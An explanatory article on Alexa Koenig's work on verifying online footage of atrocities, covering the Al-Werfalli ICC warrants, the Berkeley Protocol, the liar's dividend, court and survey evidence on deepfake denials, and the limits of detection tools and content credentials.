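# Alexa Koenig on the liar's dividend and authenticating evidence in the generative AI era

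## Online footage as evidence of atrocities, and Koenig's work up to 2022

Alexa Koenig is a legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on how photographs, videos and posts from the internet can help prove war crimes and other atrocities. Much of this material is open source information, which any member of the public can get online by looking, paying or filing a request. Lawyers also use the term user-generated evidence for anything people record on their own devices, published or not, that may serve in legal proceedings. Since 2022 Koenig has increasingly studied how such evidence is affected by generative AI, which produces realistic images, sound and video on demand. This software may lead judges to accept a fabricated video, or to reject a real one because the person it incriminates calls it fabricated.

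Koenig is co-faculty director of Berkeley's Human Rights Center and a research professor of law, according to Just Security's author profile, *Alexa Koenig*. Koenig also co-founded and directs the Center's Investigations Lab, where students and professionals learn to use social media and other digital content in human rights cases. Koenig helped to establish the Technology Advisory Board of the prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Koenig co-chaired the board "for many years", according to the University of Colorado's *Alexa Koenig*, and was co-chair by April 2020, when Atlas Women published *Alexa Koenig*, and still in mid-2022.

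The Center opened in 1994, and its early investigators exhumed mass graves and used DNA to identify the dead. Koenig explained why it turned to digital material in a mid-2022 podcast interview, WhoWhatWhy's *The Power of Technology to Bear Witness to War Crimes*. In about 2011, the Center sent a researcher to the ICC, where many cases were failing at an early stage. The researcher reported that judges faulted the prosecutors for relying on survivors' testimony with too little corroboration. Koenig and colleagues then spent a decade asking whether phone videos, satellite images and online posts could support such testimony or show that it was wrong.

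### The Al-Werfalli videos

On 15 August 2017, ICC judges ordered the arrest of Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite Libyan unit then fighting in Benghazi. The ICC's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) covers seven incidents, all on video, in which 33 people died. In the earliest, which appeared on Facebook on 3 June 2016, Al-Werfalli shoots a hooded person with his arms in the air. In three others, only the men with him fire, shooting their kneeling prisoners after he raises his left hand and sweeps it down. The last video appeared on 23 July 2017 and shows the killing of 20 people in orange jumpsuits, most of them after Al-Werfalli reads out what he calls a decree.

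This was the first ICC warrant to rest largely on evidence from social media, as the international lawyer Emma Irving pointed out two days later. The judges also drew on witness interviews, the brigade's internal orders and reports by international organisations. Irving (2017), in *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant*, complained that the judges had not disclosed who verified the videos, or how. Irving also noted that the standard of proof was low at that stage. An arrest warrant requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect committed the crime. Judges need "substantial grounds" to confirm the charges, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, so footage that suffices for a warrant might count for less at trial.

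The judges said more a year later in the ICC's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018), which concerns the shooting of ten blindfolded people outside a Benghazi mosque on 24 January 2018. The prosecutor submitted a report from an independent institute, whose experts found no trace of forgery in the locations, weapons or persons shown in the video, and a witness confirmed the place. The judges held that the video had "sufficient indicia of authenticity" for that stage of the case. The video shows the gunman mainly from behind, and his face does not identify him, so the judges used other evidence to identify him. This included a public statement by a spokesperson for the Libyan National Army, the coalition in which the brigade fought, that Al-Werfalli had admitted the killings.

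Al-Werfalli died in 2021, as L'Orient Today's *The ICC makes public an arrest warrant issued against a Libyan militiaman* reports, so no trial court ever tested the videos as evidence against him. A court may still test them, because the ICC has since unsealed a warrant for Seif Suleiman Sneidel, a suspected member of a sub-unit that Al-Werfalli led. Libya Security Monitor's *LNA officer wanted on an unsealed ICC arrest warrant* lists three executions with 23 victims, and their dates and death toll match three of the seven filmed incidents.

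### From a phone to a courtroom

Koenig told WhoWhatWhy that the people who handle such a video form a "chain of accountability". A witness films a killing, ideally with enough of the surroundings to show where and when it happened and who was there, then posts the video or sends it to someone. An investigator finds it, saves it in a form that a court can rely on, and checks it. A lawyer then has to present it in a way that judges can follow. In an ICC case about the destruction of historic buildings in Timbuktu, the judges could click on any of nine sites on an interactive platform to see satellite images, videos and photographs of it.

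Investigators had no universal standard for the middle of this chain until December 2020, when the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center released a manual. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is for anyone who investigates international crimes or human rights violations online, from court staff to volunteers. Koenig directed its development, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Advisory Council*, but the views in it are not hers alone. She sat on the coordinating committee with two colleagues from the Center, Lindsay Freeman and Eric Stover, and the drafters held more than 150 consultations with experts. The manual sets out principles and procedures rather than particular tools, because tools go out of date. The final edition, the United Nations' *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), followed two years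 later and is not binding on any court.

Under the Protocol, an investigator who finds a relevant video should at least save the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. It is also good practice to record a hash value, a code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Analysts then work on copies, leaving the original untouched, and a written chain of custody lists everyone who has had control of the original. Investigators need to act quickly because platforms remove graphic content, and the most graphic videos can be the best evidence. A hash can show that nobody has altered the file since the investigator collected it, but it can't show what happened to the file before then.

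Once a party offers the video in court, the judges have several things to decide:

- Relevance: whether the video makes some fact in the case more or less probable.
- Authenticity: whether it is what the party offering it says it is.
- Reliability: how far the judges can trust it as a record of what happened.
- Weight: how much it should count in the final decision, next to all the other evidence.

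International tribunals also weigh a video's probative value, its power to prove or disprove a disputed fact, against any unfairness to the accused. They generally admit evidence more readily than some national courts do, so sloppy collection is more likely to reduce the weight judges give a video than to get it excluded. The mosque video shows why relevance, authenticity and probative value need to be assessed separately. It was plainly relevant and, according to the expert's report, authentic, but on its own it was weak proof of who fired.

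### Verification by source, file and content

Investigators verify online material by establishing whether it is accurate. Authentication comes later, when a lawyer makes a showing to the court. The OHCHR manual divides verification into source, technical and content analysis, whose results investigators should compare for consistency.

Source analysis starts with provenance, the record of where an item came from. The drafters prefer the phrase "first copy found online", since an earlier copy may have vanished or circulated in private messages. The investigator then examines the posting account's history, affiliations and funding, and whether its other posts suggest that the person behind it was in the country. A video by an unknown author can still be authenticated in other ways. It was unclear who had posted what in the Al-Werfalli footage, though Irving thought that at least some of it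 came from the brigade's own media office. That source would be partisan, but unlikely to be trying to frame its own commander.

Technical analysis examines the file itself. Its metadata, which records when, where and how someone made or changed the file, may answer many questions about a video, but platforms often remove it when a user uploads the video. Forensic experts can also look for signs of manipulation, as the institute did for the ICC's second warrant.

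In content analysis, investigators check what is visible or audible against facts that other people can confirm. They find the place by matching a skyline or road junction to a map (geolocation), and the length of shadows helps them work out the time (chronolocation). Other recordings and witnesses may support or contradict the scene. The drafters warn that recognising people by face or gait should be left to trained specialists because amateurs get it wrong.

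### Fakes, and the 2019 essay

Footage can deceive in several ways, and the terms are easy to confuse. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or altered artificially, especially with AI. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media that convincingly shows a person or event that was not so. A shallowfake needs no AI: someone takes real footage and cuts it, or changes its speed. In misattribution the footage is real and unaltered, and only the claim about it is false. Koenig's example, in the WhoWhatWhy interview, was a photograph of two huddled children that people had circulated as orphans in Myanmar. Reporters had earlier used it for an earthquake in Nepal, and it actually came from Vietnam in 2007. (Koenig called this a "shallow fake", a looser use of the word.)

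The phrase "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes*, an article by two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), who posted a first draft that July. The published version uses the phrase for a side effect of deepfake technology, which makes it easier for liars to escape blame for what really happened. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, someone whom real footage shows doing wrong can deny it and hope to be believed, or at least to create doubt.

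Koenig (2019) took up deepfakes in *Half the Truth is Often a Great Lie*, a sole-authored essay for international lawyers published that August. Koenig began with one of the Al-Werfalli videos and asked what would follow if someone had doctored it so that he appeared to commit his opponents' crimes. Koenig thought this unlikely, but in theory such a fake could lead to a false conviction, and the spread of fakes could undermine trust in journalism, human rights advocacy and law. Koenig was mostly worried about lawyers being fooled. The essay cites Chesney and Citron at length on the wider harms, but it does not use the term "liar's dividend" or discuss a guilty commander dismissing a true video.

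Deepfakes at that time came from generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of competing neural networks. A generator produces an image from a stock of real ones, a discriminator scores how well it matches them, and the cycle repeats until the result looks real. Koenig thought these fakes were hard to catch because few lawyers had training in checking images, the software was getting better and cheaper, and malicious actors were wearing down public trust in facts and in the people who supply them.

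Koenig's recommendations covered law, education and technology. Koenig discussed legal liability for people who make or spread harmful fakes, while allowing harmless ones such as a film studio's recreation of a dead actress. National laws were still narrow. One British bill on image-based sexual abuse, for example, set penalties for pornographic deepfakes. Any new laws would have to take into account the companies that control the platforms. Koenig also described early detection tools, software that estimates whether an item is fake, and passed on a warning from the forensics specialist Hany Farid that none is perfect and that forgers will learn to beat them.

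The most practical advice was about education. Lawyers should keep several hypotheses open about any video and learn to check both its source and its content. A year later, the Berkeley Protocol would add a separate analysis of the file itself. The checks include whether the person who posted the video could have been there and whether the shadows and weather fit. For example, a sunny photograph supposedly taken at six in the morning in Sweden in December should raise suspicion. Other phones may have recorded the same event, and the gold standard was to compare documents, physical evidence and testimony. For that reason, Koenig judged international lawyers far safer than journalists, who may have only minutes to decide.

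This advice has aged unevenly. One of the tell-tale signs in the essay, eyes that stay open too long, was a defect of the software of the time. Checks on place, time and independent witnesses hold up better because they do not depend on how the forger made the image, but they do require the other recordings to be genuine. Koenig foresaw that coordinated groups might plant doctored material to corroborate a fake, and answered that contradictory content would often be available. She offers no evidence for that answer in the essay, and the checks depend on it more as it becomes easier to forge footage of the same event from several angles.

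### Ukraine, 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought these questions to a wide audience, and Interview Her's *Alexa Koenig* lists interviews that spring with Politico, NPR, the Washington Post and others. Koenig's first point was the volume of footage. In earlier wars, investigators had gone door to door in search of rare footage, Koenig told the Canadian broadcaster in CBC's *Could social media hold evidence of alleged Russian war crimes?* (2022), but now the work was "finding the signal through the noise". Eyal Weizman, who began by tracking secret American drone strikes, also called the amount of data staggering in a radio report carried by KPBS (2022), but stressed the benefit of being able to connect one video to another until a story emerges.

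Koenig told WhoWhatWhy that Syria was the first milestone because of the quantity of video on YouTube. Ukraine was the next because of the variety of platforms, which now included TikTok and Telegram as well as Facebook and Twitter. War crimes units with little money had to store terabytes of footage. Nobody could watch millions of videos, so Koenig hoped that machine learning would narrow a million down to a thousand, with people still in charge.

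Even as the amount of footage grew, it left gaps in the record. Who owns a phone and dares to post varies with sex, age and place, and a ruined hospital is far easier to film than a rape behind closed doors. In a study by Koenig and a colleague at Swansea University, investigators and gender experts feared that judges would come to expect video, and that sexual violence, already hard to prove, would become even harder to prove.

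Koenig began her discussion of trustworthiness with genuine footage. She described psychology experiments in which viewers of a staged interrogation changed their minds about who had behaved badly when the camera moved from behind one person's shoulder to behind the other's, although the script stayed the same. She then turned to recycled photographs and finally to deepfakes, a technology she said was "getting better and better". Koenig said that propaganda was ancient but now travelled at a new speed and scale, and that somebody in the chain had to work out whether a post was "propaganda or a deepfake or something we can actually count on". Text-to-image generators reached the public in the months after that interview.

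## Real footage dismissed as fake: the warning from 2022 onward and the evidence for it

In the 2019 essay, Koenig worried mostly that a fake would fool lawyers, but by early 2023 the emphasis had changed. In *Interview with Alexa Koenig*, Parker asked whether deepfakes threatened the reliability of open source evidence, and Koenig answered "yes and no". Koenig said the biggest risk at that time, politically and to some extent practically, was the liar's dividend, a view Koenig credited to "many others". Koenig also saw a big risk in shallowfakes and images with a false context, and still recommended the Berkeley Protocol's checks on source, file and content as the remedy for deepfakes.

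The warning is that a suspect can call a genuine video fake and leave the people who rely on it to show that it is real. The denial is easy to make and needs no detail, because people already accept that such a fake is possible. Those relying on the video then have to find the original file, the person who filmed it, other recordings from the same street, or an expert. If they can't, the doubt remains, and in a criminal trial that may be enough for an acquittal.

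Researchers from WITNESS, which supports the use of video in human rights work, and the TRUE project, which studies trust in user-generated evidence, wrote in Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* that falling trust in online material was already affecting the work of grassroots groups. WITNESS had found this by consulting groups in Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia and the United States. A small group that must prove every clip genuine has less time and money for documenting abuses, and one mistake can ruin its reputation. The researchers feared an "epistemic injustice" in which the people with the least power are also the least believed.

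Some of the records that could settle such a dispute belong to the platforms. In August 2024 Koenig appeared on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, in an episode called "Exhibit X: The Courts", about how the ICC obtains evidence from social media companies and how generative AI has affected evidence in court. The relationship with the companies had started from very little. When Koenig began setting up meetings with judges and technology executives in 2011, most of the executives had never heard of the ICC, according to Computer Says Maybe's *What is an expert witness… in tech?*

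### Three harms, and a cheerleading case

*Open-source imagery is transforming investigations of international crimes* (Zarmsky, Koenig and McDermott, September 2024) introduced a guide for judges that the three had written with colleagues. People who co-wrote the guide described three harms in the British barristers' magazine Counsel: lawyers may leave out relevant footage, judges may rely on a fake without knowing it, and judges may reject real footage as "potentially fake".

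Only the last of these is the liar's dividend, although fear of it could lead a lawyer to leave out good footage. Reducing all three at once is hard. A judge who demands more proof for every video will admit fewer fakes but also exclude more genuine videos, and lawyers who notice this will offer fewer of them. The worry about relying on fakes extends well beyond war crimes. A judge named Yew, quoted in the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, feared that a litigant could obtain a certified copy of a false record and present it as authentic.

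The Counsel article's main example of the liar's dividend comes from Pennsylvania, where police arrested a mother for harassment in 2021, alleging that she had made deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. The officer in charge said that anyone with a smartphone could now do this. The videos later turned out to be real. According to the article, the rivals denied that the videos were genuine because they didn't want to be linked to the behaviour in them.

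The case shows that an official can accept a claim of fakery too readily, and that doing so can harm a third person, here the woman accused of making the fakes. It is weaker evidence about trials, because the mistake occurred at the start of an investigation and was later discovered. An international prosecutor who offers a video of a killing as evidence will normally have had it examined first.

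### Does the denial work on the public?

The most direct test is a set of five online survey experiments that three political scientists ran between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 adults in all. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four American politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. None was in office or running for it at the time. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a response from the politician, which in four of the experiments was either silence or a false claim that the story was misinformation.

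The politician made the false claim in one of two ways, either stressing that it was hard to know what was true any more or blaming political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. In two of the experiments, which had the same design and ran almost two years apart, some participants saw a video of the remark and others read a text version. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with when the politician said nothing. In this kind of research, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

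| Politician's claim | Text, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Feb 2021 | Video, Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

The lie helped the politician when the report was in text. In the first experiment, it cut the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. With video, it helped in only one of four tests, which took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. More people also knew about deepfakes by then: the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. If that greater awareness explains the result, the lie may be becoming more effective against video. The comparison between text and video is imperfect, though, because the politician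 in the video condition had to allege that someone had built a deepfake, which is a larger claim than saying that a story is untrue.

Two other results make the warning look less dramatic. In one experiment, the false claim won more support than an apology but was not significantly better than a plain denial. Awareness of fakes may therefore have added little to the old tactic of denial, although it may also have made plain denials more effective than they used to be. In another experiment, a fact-check removed the claim's already small gain in support. It is also unclear how much the claim changed what people believed. When the researchers asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, belief fell from 44% to about 35%, but answers to less precise questions in earlier experiments had shown no clear change.

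These experiments are better evidence about voters than about judges. An international judge hears both sides, can call for an expert and has to give reasons, whereas the participants saw one report and one reply. The scandals also involved insults rather than killings, and the researchers finished their surveys before realistic AI video was widely available. The results matter to international justice mainly because governments decide whether to fund courts and arrest suspects, and governments answer to voters like the participants.

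### Juries and judges

A trial gives the other side a chance to reply, which seems to make a large difference. In September 2023 the TRUE project recorded a fictional criminal trial built around a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, then showed the trial to mock jurors and analysed transcripts of their deliberations. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, report that deepfakes were not central to the discussion. The jurors generally accepted that the video was authentic because they trusted the expert witness. They spent most of their time on whether the evidence as a whole proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

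The jurors did hesitate to rely on the video, because the person who filmed it could not testify. That is a problem for open source evidence, since investigators often don't know who filmed a clip. The reassuring part of the finding depends on an expert whom the jurors trust, and it doesn't apply directly to the ICC, where professional judges decide. Judges may question the expert's methods more closely than a jury would, but they are also less likely to be swayed by a vague suggestion that footage is fake.

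Teaching people about deepfakes can do harm. In another experiment, Jenkins and colleagues gave participants feedback on how well they had told real videos from fake ones. Their accuracy did not improve, but they became more inclined to suspect that later videos were deepfakes. A training course that only makes judges suspicious would increase the risk of their rejecting real footage.

Actual cases point the same way as the mock trial. The TRUE project's review of international and domestic case law, which Just Security published in 2024, found that lawyers challenge user-generated evidence in many ways but rarely suggest that AI made it. When they have done so, it has not helped much:

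- In United States v. Reffitt, a prosecution over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the defence lawyer alleged that incriminating evidence might be a deepfake. The jury convicted Guy Reffitt in March 2022.
- In Huang v. Tesla, a lawsuit over the failure of a semi-automatic car, the company's lawyers argued that a recorded interview with Elon Musk might be a deepfake. Jenkins and colleagues count this among the unsuccessful attempts.
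- In United States v. Doolin, the court admitted a video although the defence argued that it could be a deepfake, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), from an American association of court leaders.

In these cases, an unsupported claim of fakery wasn't enough to keep footage out or prevent a conviction, but it may still have had an effect. After a court admits a video, the judge or jury must decide how much weight to give it. When there is plenty of other evidence, no one can tell from a guilty verdict how much the jurors relied on the disputed item.

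The most useful case for international judges is Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, at the European Court of Human Rights. Investigators had used a photograph from a Russian soldier's social media profile to place him and his unit at Pavlovka, a site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Two versions of the photograph existed, one with a number on a tank behind him and one without. Russia argued that this difference and other oddities, such as a faint halo around the soldier, pointed to "potential fakery". It also argued that someone might have cloned the column of tanks from a single vehicle.

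The soldier himself had replaced his original profile picture with a version that lacked the number. The court's Grand Chamber noted this explanation in its November 2022 decision and held that the rest of Russia's argument fell "quite significantly short of establishing that the photograph has been fabricated". The judges thus expected the party alleging fakery to support its allegation. But Russia had alleged ordinary editing rather than AI, and the dispute was between states. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor carries the burden of proof, so a judge has less freedom to hold a defendant's weak allegation of fakery against them.

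There may be no example yet of real footage being dismissed as fake in an atrocity trial. Jenkins and colleagues, writing before June 2025, had seen none. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* asserts that parties have challenged genuine evidence of grave violations in court as AI-generated, but it names no case. The TRUE project's review of case law deserves more weight.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has argued since 2020 that American courts can deal with deepfakes under their existing rules, and defended that view in a talk summarised by Starling Lab (2026). Courts have faced faked photographs since the 1860s, and lawyers can already challenge an item's origin, its chain of custody or the integrity of the file. Judges could also require that a witness who vouches for a video was at the scene. Lawyers who knowingly offer false evidence risk losing their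 licence. Pfefferkorn accepts that the liar's dividend is now a courtroom tactic, but judges have found the argument dubious.

A survey of federal judges in January 2026 supports this. Of the more than 900 who replied, 98% had met no deepfake challenge in their courts. Only 15 had, and 5 of those thought that rule changes deserved consideration. Yvonne McDermott Rees, who co-wrote the 2024 guide with Koenig and others, is similarly calm about the novelty of the problem. Judges' task is becoming more complex, but manipulation "has always been around", McDermott Rees said in Justice Info's *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?*

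Others think the past is a poor guide. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article about national security cases, accepts that courts coped with earlier problems such as social media evidence, but argues that even experts will soon struggle to identify fakes, especially those made by states. This objection is stronger for the ICC than for an ordinary American court, because the ICC investigates commanders and officials who may have a state's resources behind them. The duty of honesty that stops lawyers from using a video they know is false also gives less protection there, because an investigator may find a good fake online and believe it.

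The survey and the case law record only challenges that somebody made and a judge noticed. They miss genuine videos that lawyers drop to avoid an argument and fakes good enough that nobody challenges them. The courts therefore provide fairly strong evidence about open claims of fakery, weak evidence about fakes that succeed, and almost none about footage that lawyers leave out.

### Denial in wartime

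Outside court, people now routinely dismiss real footage as fake. On 28 February 2026 American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later the foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. Bereaved families had to prove that their children's deaths were real. Later checks confirmed that the photograph was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) point out in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and that its opponents were now doing the same to evidence of violence against Iranians.

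The one difference from the original warning is that the people who called the picture fake had not carried out the strike. They disliked the government that posted it, and some may have sincerely believed what they said. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) describes a similar case. Users of the social network Bluesky decided that Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, was an AI creation because words on his blanket were misspelt. Alimardani and Rigot explain that garbled English is common on mass-produced textiles, but Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real.

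Releasing more real footage doesn't always convince sceptics. In March 2026, a trick of the light in a genuine video seemed to give the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a sixth finger, and a rumour spread that he was dead and that AI had produced a double. He then posted a clip from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands. Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, reports that sceptics called this clip fake too, and that a detection tool's wrong result bolstered their claim.

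Fake images of real deaths make matters worse, because anyone who wants to deny the deaths can point to the fake. An official Iranian account illustrated the Minab strike with a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack, which the news agency AFP found was very likely AI-generated. In April a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI image of bloody streets in Tehran as a record of the government's killing of protesters in January. Fact-checkers exposed it, but Alimardani and Rigot argue that it still helped the government, which could use it to cast doubt on all documentation of the killings.

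Such cases show that denials spread, but not how many people they persuade, and journalists tend to report the most striking ones. They are also a poor guide to how judges will behave. Alimardani and Rigot stress that a false claim only has to create "an interval of doubt" before the correction arrives. A court can usually wait for the correction. The European Court, for example, ruled on the soldier's photograph eight years after the attacks. Delay does more damage earlier, when investigators need witnesses to come forward and governments to cooperate.

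Judges will find it harder to authenticate images when the original record shows little. During the January crackdown, Iranian guards searched phones at checkpoints and detained people who had protest footage. Contacts in the city of Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement, showing only the ground because raising the phone any higher was too dangerous. An investigator can't match such a picture to a skyline or identify anyone in it. If a defendant called it fake, a careful judge might have good reason to give it little weight, even though it was real.

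## The 2024 guide for judges, and the limits of detection and provenance tools

In May 2024, Koenig and nine other lawyers and researchers published a guide for judges who have to decide how far to trust online images. *Evaluating digital open source imagery* (McDermott Rees, Murray and colleagues, 2024) explains the most common techniques of open source investigators, so that judges can assess the results without doing the investigating themselves. The guide came out in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Ukrainian, according to WITNESS's *Pioneering Guide Helps Judges to Navigate Digital Open Source Evidence* (2024).

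Three of the ten, Vazquez Llorente, Zarmsky and Murray, explain in *Evaluating Digital Open Source Imagery* why they think judges need the guide. Courts and UN inquiries may receive online footage that a charity, an academic or a journalist has already analysed, so someone has to assess the analysis as well as the footage. Each part of the guide covers one issue, such as metadata or location, defines the terms, and uses examples to explain the techniques and their shortcomings. The authors stress corroboration, and want online footage to complement traditional evidence rather than replace it. They also note that an inauthentic image may still have some value as evidence. For instance, a staged video might help to prove that someone ran a propaganda campaign.

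### One video, question by question

If a prosecutor offers a video of soldiers shooting villagers that an anonymous account posted online, the judge can't tell who runs the account but can check what else it has posted. In 2014 millions of people watched a video that seemed to show a Syrian boy rescuing a girl from gunfire, but a professional crew had filmed it in Malta. The guide's co-authors point out in Counsel that the account had never posted anything like it before, whereas people who filmed the war tended to post often. Video from an unknown source calls for extra care but needn't be excluded. BBC researchers used other details to verify an anonymous video of the killing of two women and two children in Cameroon. The video helped to convict the killers, according to Zarmsky and colleagues.

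The file's metadata may give one or more dates. A video in the guide has two creation times. Researchers concluded that one showed when someone had saved the file to a computer, and the other when the video was recorded. If the video of the soldiers had two such times, a judge who relied on the wrong one might conclude that their unit was elsewhere that day. A judge who saw both without an explanation might suspect tampering. It therefore helps to ask what each entry records, and to remember that people can change or delete metadata.

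Geolocation can work without a landmark, because the relative positions of ordinary objects such as a tree, a lamppost and a fence can identify a spot. Researchers at the University of Essex matched features to satellite images to confirm the location of a video about the alleged killing of protesters in Nigeria. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, can show that footage comes from somewhere other than claimed. One video that news media presented as a Turkish attack on northern Syria in 2019 came from a gun range in Kentucky.

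Weather, shadows and changing signs help establish when the video was filmed. The judge should also ask why somebody posted it. If the account supports the other side in the war, the footage may still be accurate, but whoever posted it may have cut what happened before the shooting.

These questions work best against misattribution, which the co-authors described in Counsel as the most common problem they had seen. In 2024 they found deepfakes from Ukraine and Gaza relatively easy to spot, because the sound didn't match the picture or a hand had the wrong number of fingers. They expected such signs to disappear soon.

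Koenig's sole-authored article from the preceding winter, *International Verification Standards for Open Source Videos* (2024), focuses more on the people who do the checking. It argues for international standards and presents the Berkeley Protocol as a minimum. Investigators start by making a plan and assessing the risks, before they search for any video. Koenig also calls for consistency and training among the lawyers and people from many other backgrounds who handle such footage. Judges could measure an investigator's work against a shared standard. This comparison can show that the investigator was careful, but a careful investigator may still be wrong about the video.

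### Detection tools

When the guide's co-authors train judges, police or journalists, the trainees most often ask whether software can tell them if an item is real. The co-authors give two reasons in Counsel for not relying on it. First, detection tools are far from reliable, and they typically do worse on grainy or low-resolution footage and on languages other than English, all of which are common in conflicts. Second, courts may come to expect a software verdict and give little weight to a video without one, even where a witness or investigator could vouch for it more reliably. Koenig's September 2024 article with Zarmsky and McDermott also concludes that no single tool is enough and that nobody can rely on AI alone to tell real from fake, but it doesn't give those two reasons.

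A later experiment suggests that the first reason was, if anything, understated. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators each produced a fake from the description, making a set of 1,400 images called SLED-1400. They showed 136 people without forensic training ten real and ten fake images each, and tested four general-purpose AI models and three specialised detectors on the whole set. The table leaves out "unsure" answers.

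| Who or what judged the images | Real photos wrongly called fake | Fakes caught | Fakes caught from the hardest generator for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 people | 35.8% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| Four general AI models, average | 0% | 44.1% | 5.9% |
| ViT-Det | 2.5% or less | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| CNNDetect | 2.5% or less | 1.2% | 0% |
| UnivFD | 2.5% or less | 0% | 0% |

The specialised detectors did worst. Their low false-alarm rate is not very reassuring, because a tool that labels every image real would never flag a genuine photograph as fake. The general models' confidence was also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5 out of 7, but only 29% when it gave 7.

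The study used still photographs of household objects, not grainy or foreign-language video, so it doesn't test the co-authors' point directly. It shows that detection tools can also fail on ordinary pictures made by a recent generator. The three detectors date from 2020 to 2023, so a newer one might do better, though generators have improved too. The human results matter more for the liar's dividend. People rejected over a third of the real photographs, and more than half of the real receipts, often because they took creases and warped paper for signs of AI. They knew that some images were fake and had no case file or witness to help them, so a judge should do better. But atrocity footage also has plenty of innocent flaws that could be mistaken for signs of AI.

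Even a good tool can mislead a court if fakes are rare. In an invented example, a tool checks 900 real clips and 100 fake ones, catching 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 10% of the real clips. It flags 90 of each, so a flagged clip is as likely to be real as fake. If half the clips were fake, about nine in ten flagged clips would be fake. A judge who hears that a tool is "90% accurate" therefore also needs to know how common fakes are in that kind of material, which usually nobody knows.

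The second reason is a prediction that shows little sign of coming true so far. Mock jurors in the TRUE project's study accepted a video because they trusted a human expert, and they did not ask for a software assessment.

### Watermarks and content credentials

Detection tools search a finished file for traces of AI, while watermarks and content credentials depend on information that software adds when it makes or edits the file.

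A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal that an AI generator hides in an image or sound and that matching software can read. Finding one is good evidence that the generator was used in making the file. Not finding one proves little, because some companies don't use watermarks and anyone can run an open-weight generator without one on their own computer. Tan and colleagues point out that a forger can also remove a watermark by using a second program to lightly repaint the picture.

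Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a record of how the file was made and edited. A cryptographic signature ties the record to the file, so verification fails if someone later changes either. This can improve on the hash value an investigator records, because the record can begin when the camera takes the picture rather than when the investigator downloads the file.

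*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) explains that a valid credential by itself shows only that nobody has altered the signed statements and that they belong to the file. It doesn't show that the statements were true, that the device was trustworthy, or that the event happened as the picture suggests, since a camera can also attach valid credentials to footage of a staged execution.

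Much atrocity footage will have no credentials. Platforms and messaging apps often strip a file's metadata, many phones never create a signed record, and the Al-Werfalli videos are older than the standard. Dashti would ordinarily treat a missing credential as neutral, and would count it against a video only if the device should have produced a credential or there were evidence that somebody had removed one.

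Koenig appears to have said little about either technique. The September 2024 article with Zarmsky and McDermott mentions neither, and the Counsel article has one sentence on watermarks, saying that software may detect them in AI-generated content, so it is unclear how much weight Koenig would give a valid credential.

### Who gets to verify

If some footage comes with a signed history, judges may start to distrust footage without one. In *Old Doubts, New Doubts*, McDermott, Queener and Simon (2024) fear that courts could accept only "a small set of technically privileged materials". Police and other state bodies have the means to keep such records, and courts tend to believe them when they dismiss a claim of fakery. Victims often have neither advantage. The warning is more persuasive because Queener and Simon work at the Starling Lab, which promotes technical methods of capturing and preserving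 evidence. They want more people to use those methods, but they don't want courts to reject genuine footage recorded without them.

Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, think the damage began before generative AI. After Syrians and others started filming abuses on their own phones, a profession developed to meet the standards of international courts. Expertise and the power to verify then moved from the communities under attack to institutions in the Global North. Hamilton and Okeowo fear that expensive tools against synthetic media will have the same effect.

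One of their examples shows what outsiders miss. WITNESS, where Okeowo works, trained Rohingya people to archive videos of the Myanmar military's atrocities in 2017. The archivists knew that Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung were different places, though a stranger might have taken the names for two spellings of one. The military had razed some villages, and Google Maps used the government's names, so satellite images and maps were of limited use. People who remembered where the villages had stood went there and sent back coordinates.

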